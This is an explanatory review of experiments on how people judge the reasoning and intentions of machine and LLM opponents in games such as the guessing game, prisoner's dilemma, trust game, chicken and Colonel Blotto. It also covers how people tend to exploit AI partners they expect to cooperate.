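# How people judge the rationality and intentions of AI opponents in strategic games, and whether they would believe an AI's threats

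## Games, beliefs about an opponent, and how machine opponents are studied

Two strangers have £10 to divide. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and leaves both with nothing. The proposer offers £2 and would keep £8. If a computer program makes the same offer instead, refusing still costs the recipient £2, but her reasons for refusing may change. If the offer felt insulting, she has to decide whether a program can insult anyone. If she wanted to deprive the proposer of the £8, it matters whether anyone would have received it.

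For more than fifty years, economists and psychologists have run experiments in which people play games against machines. These experiments give evidence about how well people think a machine opponent reasons, what goals they think it has, and whether they think it acts intentionally. Someone threatened by a machine has to make the same judgements before deciding whether to believe the threat.

A *machine opponent* here is any opponent that experimenters describe to participants as non-human. It may be a random device, a scripted program, a learning algorithm or a large language model (LLM), an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that is trained on text and produces text. Sometimes the description is false and a person makes the choices.

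### Why a good choice depends on beliefs

A strategic game is a situation where each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the best result, given what they believe the others will do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only their own.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, used these payoffs, with player A's first:

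| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 90, 90 | 0, 120 |
| **A defects** | 120, 0 | 40, 40 |

A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates (120 against 90) or defects (40 against 0), and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would earn more if both cooperated.

In a single round, a player who cares only about money can ignore what the opponent is like, but not when the game is repeated. Suppose that after every round there is a 55% chance of another, one of the values that Blonski and colleagues tested, and that the opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects for good. A player who is sure of this expects about 200 points in total from cooperating and about 169 from defecting at once. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to behave this way or to defect from the start expects about 124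 points from cooperating until the opponent defects and about 129 from defecting throughout. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but the player's belief about the opponent changes which choice is best.

In the guessing game, or p-beauty contest, a player's best choice depends on how well they expect others to reason. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to some fraction *p* of the average, often two thirds. If every player reasons perfectly and expects the same of the rest, all choose 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. Real players rarely reason that far, and *level-k reasoning* models how many steps they take. Level-0 players choose without strategy, so their guesses average about 50. When *p* is two thirds, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0 with 33, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1 with 22, and so on. Against level-1 players,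 someone who chooses 0 loses to anyone who chooses 22. A person's guess against a machine is therefore some evidence of how many steps of reasoning they expect from it.

Three more games come up repeatedly in this literature:

- **Chicken.** Two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if neither does, both get 0. The best response is to do the opposite of what the other driver will do, which gives an advantage to a driver who seems unable to swerve.
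- **The trust game.** An investor has £10 and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. Sending everything produces £30, and an even split leaves each with £15. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and an investor who expects this sends nothing.
- **The ultimatum game.** This is the £10 division from the opening. A recipient who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who believes that offers very little. A £5 offer, met by a recipient who would refuse anything lower, is also a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on a refusal that would cost the recipient money if she ever had to carry it out.

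### What changes when the opponent is a machine

At least four things can change when a player learns that the opponent is a machine: how well they expect it to reason, how kindly they expect it to act, how much they care about its payoff, and whether they see its actions as intentional. Experiments record choices, and a change in any of these four can lead to the same choice.

If a machine cooperates in round one of the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier and its human opponent defects in round two, she could have several reasons. She may think the program is too simple to notice and retaliate, which is a belief about its reasoning. She may want to avoid the payoff of 0 because she expects the program to defect, which is a belief about its kindness. She may be confident that it will cooperate again but not mind that software gets 0 instead of 90. Or she may normally repay kindness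 but not see the program's cooperation as kind, because she thinks it never meant to do her a favour. Economists call repaying kindness with kindness and harm with harm *reciprocity*. It depends heavily on *intent attribution*, which means treating an outcome as something the opponent meant to bring about.

The experimenter records one defection in all four cases and can tell the explanations apart only by changing something else. Proof that the program retaliates should deter a player who thought it was simple-minded, but it gives a player who feared betrayal no reason to fear it less. Paying the machine's earnings to a person should make a player more likely to cooperate if they defected because they thought nobody was losing anything.

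Expected reasoning and expected kindness are both beliefs about the machine's next move. The other two are different, because a player could predict the machine perfectly and still treat it worse than a person. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) designed the experiments in *Algorithm exploitation* around this difference between prediction and treatment, and studied what people do with an AI partner they expect to cooperate. Here, *exploitation* means taking advantage of a partner one expects to cooperate. Economists often use the word for beating an opponent by working out its pattern of play, a different skill that is better called "prediction".

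### Computer players as laboratory equipment

For most of the history of experiments with computer players, researchers used the programs to control one side of a game and had little interest in what people thought of them. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019), later published in a journal as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (March, 2021), reviewed 90 such experiments. In a market experiment about sellers, for instance, programs often played the buyers and bought at any price below their assigned value for the good, so that erratic buying would not affect the results.

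Other experimenters used programs to remove a specific motive. In 2002, Houser and Kurzban had participants play a game in which players contribute to a common pot, with computer players that replayed choices people had made in an earlier session. Participants couldn't influence those choices, so they had no reason to reward or punish the programs, and the programs received no money, so participants had no reason to be generous to them. According to March, participants in studies with this design contribute about half as much as usual. Researchers usually attribute the missing half to social motives and the remaining contributions to confusion about the game. Houser and Kurzban also told participants in each round what the programs were about to contribute. March objects that this turned a simultaneous game into a sequential one and spoiled the comparison with human groups.

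March's overall finding was that people play more selfishly and "more rationally" against computers. Here "more rationally" means closer to the equilibrium that theory predicts for self-interested players, and does not imply better judgement. Around half of the studies used programs that followed an equilibrium strategy, and in 37 of the 46 treatments with such programs, the experimenters fully explained the strategy to participants. These participants had no need to guess how the program chose its moves. March points out that some may also have copied the explained strategy because they took it to be the correct way to play. Much of this older research is therefore only weak evidence of what people believe about a machine when nobody explains it to them, which is the usual situation outside a laboratory.

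Chugunova and Sele's *We and It* (2020) is a broader review, covering 118 experiments from fields including economics, medicine and aeronautics; the published version (2022) covers 138. They too found that people behave more rationally with machines, and that they feel less pleasure at good outcomes and less anger at bad ones. They suggested that this may be because people see no intent behind what a machine does, but most of the experiments were not designed to test that explanation.

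OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, too late for either review to cover how people play against a machine that can hold a conversation.

### A real machine, or a person with a machine's label

The *label effect* is the change in people's behaviour caused by being told that their opponent is a machine, with the opponent's actual behaviour held fixed. Holding it fixed is the difficult part. If people cooperate less with a real program than with a person, that may be because the program played differently.

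One solution is to let people play every role and vary only the label their opponents see. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, did this with 2,234 participants who bargained in groups of three. The screen marked each opponent as Human or AI, but every player was human and nobody knew their own label. Any difference in the first offers must therefore come from the label. Later rounds are slightly harder to interpret, because players labelled AI may by then be reacting to how others have treated them. The design also cannot show which of the four changes the label set off. Godazgar and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves open how far people expected AI to bargain differently and how far they thought it deserved less.

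It also requires lying to participants, who may not believe the lie. When Godazgar and colleagues asked at the end, 204 of the 2,227 who answered (9.2%) said they had doubted whether the AI players were AI. *The better toolbox*, by Di Cagno, Güth and Sillari, notes that experimental economics, unlike experimental psychology, has a firm rule against deceiving participants. March excluded deceptive studies from his review.

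Economists have found ways to study beliefs about machine opponents without deceiving participants. *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) describes trading experiments in which experimenters tell participants only that algorithms may be in the market. This is true because some sessions could include them. Sessions without algorithms then show how the expectation alone affects behavior.

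Another substitute is a real program that plays like a person. Blonski and colleagues ran their prisoner's dilemma online with 1,847 participants between September 2023 and January 2024. Some faced other people, and some faced an "imitator", which picked an earlier participant at random and copied what that participant had done after the same sequence of moves, or after the nearest match on record. The rest faced an "optimizer", which had learned to earn as much as it could against the imitator. Participants knew which kind of opponent they had. The human opponents and the imitator differ in nature but behave in roughly the same way. Comparisons between the imitator and the optimizer are harder to interpret because both the opponent's conduct and its description change.

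Alekseev and Strobel distinguish AI that researchers build for a study from AI that exists for other purposes. A commercial LLM chatbot such as ChatGPT is closer to what people encounter in daily life, but researchers give up some control over how it behaves. Participants also arrive with opinions about ChatGPT, which they don't have about a program written for the study.

### The same person twice, or two groups

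In a *within-subject* design, each participant plays against both a person and a machine. Differences between people cancel out, and the experimenter learns who treats the two opponents differently and by how much. However, one encounter can affect the next. March describes a bargaining experiment by Johnson and colleagues (2002) in which people who had played against computers continued to play closer to equilibrium when they later faced humans. Participants can also guess what is being compared and behave as they think the experimenter expects.

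A *between-subject* design gives each participant only one kind of opponent. This removes the carry-over, but it needs more people and shows only average differences, so a 20-point gap between two groups could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a minority shifted a lot. Blonski and colleagues used this design. Godazgar and colleagues mixed the two designs, since many of their players had one Human and one AI opponent on the screen at once and could directly favour one over the other.

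### Who gets the machine's money

A human opponent goes home with what they earn. What happens to a program's earnings is up to the experimenter, and most experimenters have not told participants. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, went through the instructions of 160 studies:

| What participants learned about the machine's earnings | Studies |
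|---|---|
| Nothing | 132 |
| The machine earns them | 14 |
| They go to a person with no part in the task | 7 |
| Nobody receives them | 5 |
| They go to the program's creator | 2 |

They then tested all five arrangements, plus a human opponent, on separate groups in an online experiment with 1,198 participants, 899 of whom made decisions. One task was the dictator game, where a player divides money with a recipient who has no moves. The recipient cannot outwit or betray the player, and has done nothing for the player to repay. Comparing a machine whose money goes to nobody with one whose money goes to a person therefore isolates how much it matters that a person gets the money. Comparing that second machine with a human recipient shows whether putting a machine in between matters when a person gets paid either way.

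When experimenters don't say who receives a machine opponent's earnings, participants assume whatever makes selfishness easier to justify. Saying that nobody receives them is not quite accurate, because unspent earnings stay with the experimenter. March notes that a participant could in principle feel generous towards the experimenter.

Even careful designs have this problem. Blonski and colleagues did not tell participants where the imitator's earnings went, and the money stayed in the research budget. The imitator was therefore a different kind of player from a human opponent and, most likely, one whose losses hurt nobody. Either difference could explain a drop in cooperation between the group that played humans and the group that played the imitator.

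## How well people expect a machine to reason

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) compares how the same people play a guessing game against humans and against two LLMs. The target is two thirds of the average number chosen, so players who expect deeper reasoning from the others generally have a reason to choose a lower number. Players win by predicting each other's numbers, so it matters less than in most games who collects a machine's winnings. Expectations about a machine's reasoning also matter when it makes a threat, because the person threatened has to judge whether it has worked out what happens if they refuse.

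### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

Barak and Costa-Gomes ran their experiment in April 2024 with 72 students, recruited mainly from quantitative subjects other than economics. The students first played six versions of the game against others in the room, then predicted the others' choices in one of them. They then played against ChatGPT and Claude in a three-player game with a £3 prize, to be shared in a tie. The researchers had put the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 in February 2024, and they used the models' actual answers to determine what the students were paid. Nobody saw any results until the end of the session.

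The students chose lower numbers against the models:

| | Against two students | Against ChatGPT and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice | 29 | 23 |
| Share choosing 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Mean choice, leaving out zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |

The difference between 29 and 23 has a p-value of 0.004, which means there would be a 0.4% chance of a difference at least this large if the type of opponent had no effect. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

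The students' mean choice of 29 against each other lies between the level-1 choice of 33 and the level-2 choice of 22, while their mean of 23 against the chatbots is close to level 2. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports that people most often play this game at those two levels. On average, then, the students played as if the chatbots reasoned slightly more deeply than their fellow students. But individual students differed a lot. Half chose a lower number against the chatbots, by 18 points on average, and more than a third chose a higher one, by 7 points on average.

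Much of the shift comes from the few students who chose zero, which is the Nash equilibrium. Three did so against other students and eleven against the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes leave out everyone who chose zero in either game, the p-value rises to 0.060. (They leave out 20 students for this test, although they report only 14 choices of zero.)

They also asked the students to explain their choices. Of the eleven who chose zero against the models, six mentioned the models' ability to reason their way to zero or their familiarity with such tasks. Four others mentioned cooperation, expecting the models to choose zero so that everyone would share the prize.

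People make a similar adjustment for clever humans. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite a 2012 experiment by Agranov and colleagues, in which participants chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. The students who played against ChatGPT and Claude may therefore have treated them much like two people with a reputation for playing such games well.

### How solid the difference is

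Every student played against humans before playing against the models. People often choose lower numbers as they think about a guessing game for longer, even without feedback, so some of the drop could have come from practice. Barak and Costa-Gomes checked this by excluding the one session of four in which the human version of the main game came first. In the other three, it came fourth or fifth, after students had already had time to think. With that session excluded, the gap between the means falls from 6 points to 4.1 and the p-value rises to 0.153.

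Dropping 18 of 72 students makes any effect harder to detect, so the loss of significance alone doesn't prove much. The size of the gap is more informative. It is 6 points overall but 4.1 in three of the sessions, so it must have been about 12 in the fourth, where the students had no practice before the human version, as one would expect if practice explained a good part of the difference. The increase in zeros holds up better. In the other three sessions, 5.6% chose zero against humans and 16.7% against the models, although with 54 students the p-value is 0.066. Having students play the models first in half of the sessions would have controlled for practice.

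The instructions may also have pushed students towards lower numbers. They first repeated the text of the human game, including the statement that the other two players were participants in the same session. They then asked students to "suppose" that these players were "advanced language models", and called ChatGPT and Claude "advanced" a second time. This wording may have influenced students who had no opinion about how chatbots play guessing games.

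Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that the students who reasoned best were the most likely to choose zero against the models. To count as having high strategic ability, a student had to meet three conditions:

- choose zero in at least one two-player version of the game, where zero can never lose;
- give the best answer when told the opponents' numbers;
- make a choice that fitted their own predictions about the other students.

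Twelve students met all three conditions, but the high-ability group in the statistical test has 17 members, the number who met the last condition alone. In that test, 35.7% of the group chose zero against the models, compared with 10% of everyone else (p = 0.066). The number of high-ability students who chose zero is also unclear, since one passage implies four and another six. High-ability students may be more likely to choose zero against the models, but these figures can't establish that.

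Coricelli and Nagel (2009), in *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex*, scanned people's brains while they played the guessing game and sorted them by how many steps of reasoning their choices implied. In the model they used, high-level reasoners expect others to behave strategically, while low-level reasoners choose as if others were picking at random. A player's own ability therefore limits what their choice can reveal about how well they expect an opponent to reason. Someone who chooses 33 against a chatbot may think it picks numbers blindly, or may think it is brilliant but be unable to work out what a brilliant player would do.

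### What a choice of zero shows

Barak and Costa-Gomes conclude that students who chose zero expected the models to choose zero too, but a student with a quite different belief about the models could also have chosen zero.

If ChatGPT and Claude both choose the same number, a student who chooses 0 will win or tie. This calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the rules of the game. If the models' number is *x*, the average of the three numbers is 2*x*/3, and the target is two thirds of that, or 4*x*/9. The student is 4*x*/9 away from the target and the models are 5*x*/9 away, so the student wins if *x* is above zero. If *x* is 50, for example, the target is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. If *x* is 0, all three players tie and share the prize.

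Any number below *x* would also win, but zero is the only choice that never loses, whatever *x* is. Zero still wins if the two models choose different numbers, such as 40 and 49, as long as the higher is less than 25% above the lower.

A student therefore has a good reason to choose zero as long as she believes that the two models will choose nearly the same number. She might believe this because she thinks companies train chatbots on much the same text, so the chatbots give much the same answers. She might even think that both models are very bad at the game and will pick 50 because it is in the middle. Zero is still the right choice in that case, although she expects no strategic reasoning from them.

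This could also explain why strong reasoners might choose zero more often. In a two-player guessing game, the lower number always wins, so zero is the best choice. The three-player game becomes very similar when the two opponents choose alike, and the high-ability students had already solved the two-player game.

Six students mentioned the models' reasoning in their written explanations, which counts against this reading for those six. But they wrote the explanations after choosing and were not paid for accuracy, so some may have been justifying a choice made for another reason. Even if all six gave their real reasons, they were only six of 72 people.

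The answers about cooperation are harder to interpret. The prize is £3 however many people share it, so cooperating creates no extra money, and the three players would split it equally if they all chose the same number, whatever that number was. Expecting cooperation explains why a student would want to match the models, but not why she would pick zero. Barak and Costa-Gomes suggest that these students also recognised zero as the one shared choice that nobody would gain by abandoning. One student expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. If that means the models will pick the same number, this belief alone makes zero a good choice. Social dilemmas are a better test of whether people expect machines to cooperate when cooperation does produce more money.

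Both models chose 50. Claude chose it as a balance between the extremes, and ChatGPT gave its strategy the name of an unrelated game. An opponent who picks 50 without working out what the others will do is at level 0, so students who expected deep reasoning from these models overestimated them. This mistake did not lose them the prize, because any number below 50 won. A student who expected perfect reasoning and one who expected two identical bad guesses would both have chosen zero and won.

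Newer models played the game differently. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs chose numbers closer to the equilibrium than people do, but failed to find the winning choice in the two-player version. HSE University, where the researchers are based, reports that a model also chose a higher number when its opponents were first-year undergraduates. A belief that was wrong about ChatGPT 3.5 was therefore less wrong about models available a year later. People who play against "ChatGPT" over several years face different models, and what they learned about one version may not apply to the next.

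A better test would be to ask people to predict each model's number and pay them for accuracy. Barak and Costa-Gomes did something close to this for human opponents. They had each student spread 17 tokens, one for each other person in the session, over ranges of numbers. Giving each student two tokens for the models, one for each, would have distinguished students who expected both models to choose 0 from those who expected both to choose 50.

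### Traders who expect algorithms

Traders also have to guess how well others reason. In a classic laboratory market, six people trade an asset that pays a random dividend in each of 15 rounds. If the average dividend is 24 points, the asset is worth 360 points at the start and 24 fewer after each round. Traders can all work this out, yet prices usually climb well above the asset's value and then crash. One reason to overpay is the hope of selling later to somebody more foolish at an even higher price, and a trader who thinks the others are rational has less reason to hope for that.

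Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, tested whether the mere expectation of algorithms makes bubbles smaller. Their 216 participants formed 36 markets, in three groups of 12:

| What traders knew | Who was in the market |
|---|---|
| All traders are human | Humans only |
| There may be an algorithm | Humans only |
| There may be an algorithm | Humans and an algorithm |

The study compares the two human-only groups. The mixed markets kept the instructions truthful. Participants knew that a person would receive the algorithm's earnings, so they had less reason to treat it worse than a human trader.

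Bubbles were clearly smaller when traders expected algorithms, as the published version of *Bubbles in hybrid markets* confirms (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018). This comparison is cleaner than the one in the guessing game, because practice can't explain the difference and the opponents in the first two groups were all human.

It is less clear that traders changed their behaviour because they expected better reasoning. Farjam and Kirchkamp support that explanation by citing an experiment by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014), in which bubbles shrank after traders were reminded that everyone else had answered the same questions about how the market works. But they also cite evidence that people get less excited when they play against computers, and that excited traders produce bigger bubbles. Traders could therefore have behaved differently because they were calmer, even if they did not expect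 the algorithm to reason well.

The researchers also shaped part of what participants believed about the algorithm. They had asked a pilot group how an algorithm would trade and made a word cloud from the answers. Everyone in the main experiment saw the word cloud, whether or not they might face an algorithm, and learned that the algorithm had been programmed to match it. This made expectations more uniform without the researchers having to invent them.

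Other market experiments have not found the same effect. Leal and Hanaki (2018) and Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) both found that announcing the possible presence of robots left the quality of prices unchanged. In a trading experiment at the University of Melbourne, participants could launch and stop trading robots themselves, and bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets with only manual trading. Those traders had little reason to treat a robot as an independent mind, since another participant had decided when to switch it on. Together, these experiments suggest that the word "algorithm" can make people trade more carefully in some settings, but not reliably.

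### A tournament where people barely adjusted

A more recent experiment found that people hardly responded to LLM opponents. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (*Not Yet*, 2026) ran three tournaments of a version of the Colonel Blotto game in autumn 2025. Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. The 215 people with at least one valid entry could submit a different plan for each tournament. In the first, they faced only other people. The second added one plan from each of a set of LLMs, and the third had as many LLM plans as human ones.

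People played much the same way in all three tournaments. The most common type of plan concentrated on five states, with more than 11 trips to each. It made up 54.6% of human plans in the first, 50.2% in the second and 48.3% in the third. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people based their plans on the rules of the game and treated LLMs much like human competitors.

That is a reasonable description of what people did, but it doesn't show that they expected LLMs to think like people. In the guessing game, a player who expects opponents to reason more deeply should choose a lower number. Blotto has no equivalent rule, because a plan that beats one clever opponent may lose to another. A participant could therefore be convinced that GPT-5 would play brilliantly and still not know what to change. Reusing one plan was also easier, and the incentives to do more were weak. Participants were volunteers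 recruited through YouTube and social media, the main prizes were signed popular-science books, and all three entries were due by the same deadline, before anyone had seen a result.

Plans that concentrated on five states did well in all three tournaments. In the final tournament, half the plans came from LLMs, but humans took every place in the top ten. There, 27.1% of LLM plans divided the trips almost evenly, as a player would without thinking about opponents, compared with 6.8% of human plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 did best among the models. Anyone who assumed that LLMs in late 2025 would outthink most people at this game was wrong, although the result is weak evidence about models released since then.

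The Edinburgh students and the Blotto players are hard to compare. The students played a single game for £3 against two opponents and had an obvious way to respond, while the Blotto players faced a crowd and had no obvious response. People may well expect more reasoning from an LLM in both cases, but act on that expectation only when they can see how to respond.

### Predicting a machine over many rounds

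In repeated games, people can watch what the machine does instead of relying on their first impression. The usual test is a game such as rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose at random with particular probabilities. A player who notices an opponent departing from those probabilities, or following a predictable pattern, can take advantage of it.

*Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reviews several such experiments. In 1962, Lieberman had people play 200 rounds against a human experimenter who followed a preset random mix. The experimenter used the equilibrium mix for the first 100 rounds, then switched, without telling the players, to a mix they could beat. Players chose the best response about 20% of the time straight after the switch and about 70% of the time by the end. In 1972, Fox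 had people play 200 rounds against a computer that chose one option 60% of the time. Players began by splitting their choices almost evenly and slowly moved towards the best response, eventually choosing it about 75% of the time.

People miss a program's small departures from equilibrium play. In a 2004 experiment, Shachat and Swarthout had participants play against programs that chose their moves in fixed proportions, which varied between participants. Participants began to move towards the best response only when the program's proportions were more than 15% away from the equilibrium. Once they had noticed the departure, many chose the best response every time.

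People can also beat programs that adapt in a simple way. *Fictitious play* is an algorithm that counts how often the opponent has made each choice and picks the move that would do best if those proportions stayed the same. It tends to repeat its moves in long runs, which makes it easy to predict. Messick tested it in 1967 and told participants that the computer was "programmed to play so as to make as much money as possible". Although this described a capable opponent, participants learned to beat it. They earned well above what equilibrium play guarantees, and even more against a version that used only the last five rounds.

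Programs that also choose partly at random are harder to beat. In their 2008 experiment, Shachat and Swarthout had people play against two learning algorithms of this kind, with settings estimated from earlier games between humans. The algorithms detected a person's departures from the equilibrium more reliably than people do, but adjusted too little to profit from them. They did not earn significantly more than humans in the same role in any of the six comparisons, and they earned significantly less in two. Most of the time, people played much the same way against a human as against an algorithm, which suggests that over many rounds they respond mainly to the moves they see.

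A stronger program can beat most people at rock-paper-scissors. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, took a top entry from a programming contest for the game and trained it on about 10,000 rounds against people. It predicts an opponent's next move from sequences in their moves over up to the last 25 rounds. In 50-round matches against 176 participants, it beat 59.7% of them, lost to 33.5% and tied with the rest. People who think they are choosing at random usually follow patterns, which this algorithm could detect.

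*Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* raises the possibility that people reason less deeply when they know they are playing a computer with a fixed strategy, because they have no reason to consider what it expects them to do. This explanation doesn't apply to an adaptive program, which reacts to what they do.

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 64 students in Lyon play against each other and 76 students in Trento play against two adaptive algorithms, for 100 rounds each. The Trento students knew their opponent was a computer that would adapt to them. One algorithm used fictitious play, and the other also took into account how its own moves would influence the player. One of each player's options offered the highest payoff, 100 points. In equilibrium, players in the favoured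 role should choose this option most often, and the others should choose it least often.

Only players in the favoured role adapted their play to the algorithm they faced, and they won more against the simpler one. The others kept to much the same approach, drawn to the option with the big payoff. So even when a machine's moves show its level of reasoning, whether people respond to it depends partly on the game's incentives.

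Griessinger and colleagues also found signs of deeper strategic learning against machines than against people. The difference was clear only among players in the favoured role whose choices were already more sophisticated than average. The researchers also compared students in two countries without assigning them at random, so the result is weak evidence that a machine opponent makes people think harder.

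### Whether experience corrects the first picture

People correct their expectations through experience when the machine has a large, regular weakness and they can see the result of every round. Both conditions held for Messick's participants. But they learned to predict the machine's likely next move, and people can do that without changing their general opinion of how well computers reason.

People learn much less when the machine's advantage is small. After the rock-paper-scissors matches, Gill and colleagues let half of their participants use the same algorithm as an adviser in 50 rounds against unaided humans. Players made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and could then switch. When the recommendation differed from their first choice, they rejected it about half the time, and slightly more often in the last 25 rounds than in the first 25. Their earlier results against the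 algorithm did not significantly predict how often they followed its advice. Losing to the algorithm apparently did little to convince people that it could predict other players' moves.

This was partly understandable, because the algorithm's advantage was hard to notice during play. A player who followed every recommendation would win 35.2% of rounds and lose 30.6%, which is about two more wins than losses in a 50-round match. Participants who received good advice in the first few rounds relied on it more later, while those who saw it fail relied on it less. A few lucky or unlucky rounds could therefore shape someone's opinion of the algorithm more than its real ability did.

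There is even less evidence about how people's expectations of LLMs change with experience. The Edinburgh students learned the models' numbers only after the experiment ended, and the Blotto players submitted all their plans before seeing any results, so neither experiment shows what someone would expect from ChatGPT after playing 50 rounds against it.

Bigoni (2025) registered an experiment, *Human-Algorithm Interaction in the Centipede Game*, to measure what people expect their opponent to do. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game and take the larger share of the money, or to continue and let the total grow. A player who expects the other to end it at the next turn should end it now. Over five days in December 2025, 1,360 participants were to play, some against people and some against an algorithm, and report their beliefs about the opponent's strategy.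 The results would show whether those beliefs change with experience and whether people act on them. The registration doesn't say that the algorithm is an LLM, so the results may not show what people expect from a chatbot.

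## Why people cooperate less with machines they expect to cooperate

In nine experiments in 2019 and 2020, Karpus and colleagues compared how 1,975 people in the United States played with human and AI partners. Participants expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, but when defecting would earn them more, they returned an AI's cooperation less often than a person's.

The same attitude could affect how people respond to a machine's threats. Someone who expects a machine to back down, and doesn't care what it loses, has little reason to give way first.

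### Nine experiments with an AI partner

Karpus and colleagues wanted to distinguish distrust of machines from a willingness to exploit them, so they asked participants in the first eight experiments to predict their partner's choice as well as make their own.

Each participant played one game, once, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The researchers told them truthfully whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI was a simple program that cooperated as often as people in the same role had done, so both kinds of partner behaved alike. The trust game had 403 participants and each of the other three games in the first set had just over 200:

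| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations is statistically significant. The largest difference in behaviour is among second players in the trust game. In this version, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or leave the decision to the second player. The second player then either splits the points evenly, 70 each, or takes 100 and leaves the first player nothing. She already knows that the first player cooperated, so she takes no risk by cooperating in return, but it costs her 30 points, or 60 cents.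 Three quarters of second players gave up the 60 cents when the first player was a human, and only a third did when it was an AI.

Players who moved first trusted the AI at least as much as they trusted a human. They had no opportunity to exploit the other player, because a first player who expects cooperation earns more by cooperating too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of people who expected a human partner to cooperate also cooperated, compared with 54% of those who expected an AI partner to cooperate. Among people who expected their partner to defect, the published counts show nearly equal rates of cooperation, 7 of 41 (17%) with a human and 8 of 49 (16%) with an AI. The lower cooperation with AI therefore comes mainly from people who expected it to cooperate.

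The evidence is weaker for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken than for the trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which test only for a drop in cooperation and so reach significance more easily. With two-sided tests, which test for a difference in either direction, the overall gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The gap among second players in the trust game would be significant under any reasonable test.

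People took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more, but they showed little sign of giving up money just to finish ahead of it. The stag hunt tests whether they would, because a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns less than she would by cooperating. If both players cooperate, each gets 100 points. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the partner does, and one who cooperates alone gets nothing. Most people cooperated with both human and AI partners, and the difference of 6 percentage points in cooperation rates was not significant.

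### Repaying an act of kindness

A first player in the trust game may cooperate only because she hopes to earn 70 points instead of 30. The second player could reasonably think that she owes nothing for that. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a new game, which they called Reciprocity, and tested it with 326 people in 2020. It has up to three steps:

1. The first player ends the game or passes the decision to the second player.
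2. The second player takes a safe payoff or passes the decision back. Passing it back puts that payoff at risk and can't earn her anything extra, so it is a kindness to the first player.
3. The first player either splits the money, with a dollar for each, or keeps two dollars and leaves the second player with nothing.

Passing at the first step makes sense only if the first player expects the partner to be kind at the second. At the first step, 86% passed to a human and 91% to an AI. When the partner was kind, 43% of first players (21 of 49) split the money with a human, and 22% (11 of 51) split it with an AI. Although they had counted on kindness from both, most first players took everything, and they did so considerably more often when the partner was an AI.

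Even where people cooperated equally with AI and human partners, their reasons differed. In written explanations, those who cooperated with an AI mentioned their own interests more often, and the benefit to both players less often, than those who cooperated with a human.

The instructions may have influenced people's expectations, because in the first four experiments they said that the AI was being developed to respond to the outcomes of its decisions much as people do. To check this, Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game in 2020 with 422 people who faced an AI. They left out this description for half of the participants and told the other half that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Neither group expected the AI to cooperate less than a human would, but both still exploited it.

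### When people expect a machine to yield

Chicken is the closest of these games to a contest of threats, because each player wants the other to believe that they won't give way. Karpus and colleagues used these payoffs, with the participant's first:

| | Partner yields | Partner goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant yields** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **Participant goes ahead** | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

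Going ahead earns more on average if the partner is more than 40% likely to yield. Participants who predicted that their partner would yield rated their confidence on a scale that started at 50%, so by their own estimates, all of them would have earned more on average by going ahead. Of these participants, 27% went ahead when the partner was a human and 43% did when it was an AI.

About as many participants expected a human to yield (67%) as expected an AI to (70%), and they were about equally confident in both predictions, so they did not see the AI as a weaker opponent. But they were more willing to take 100 points and leave the other player with 20 when that player was an AI. In a real dispute, a machine with a reputation for giving way might therefore face more aggression than a person with the same reputation.

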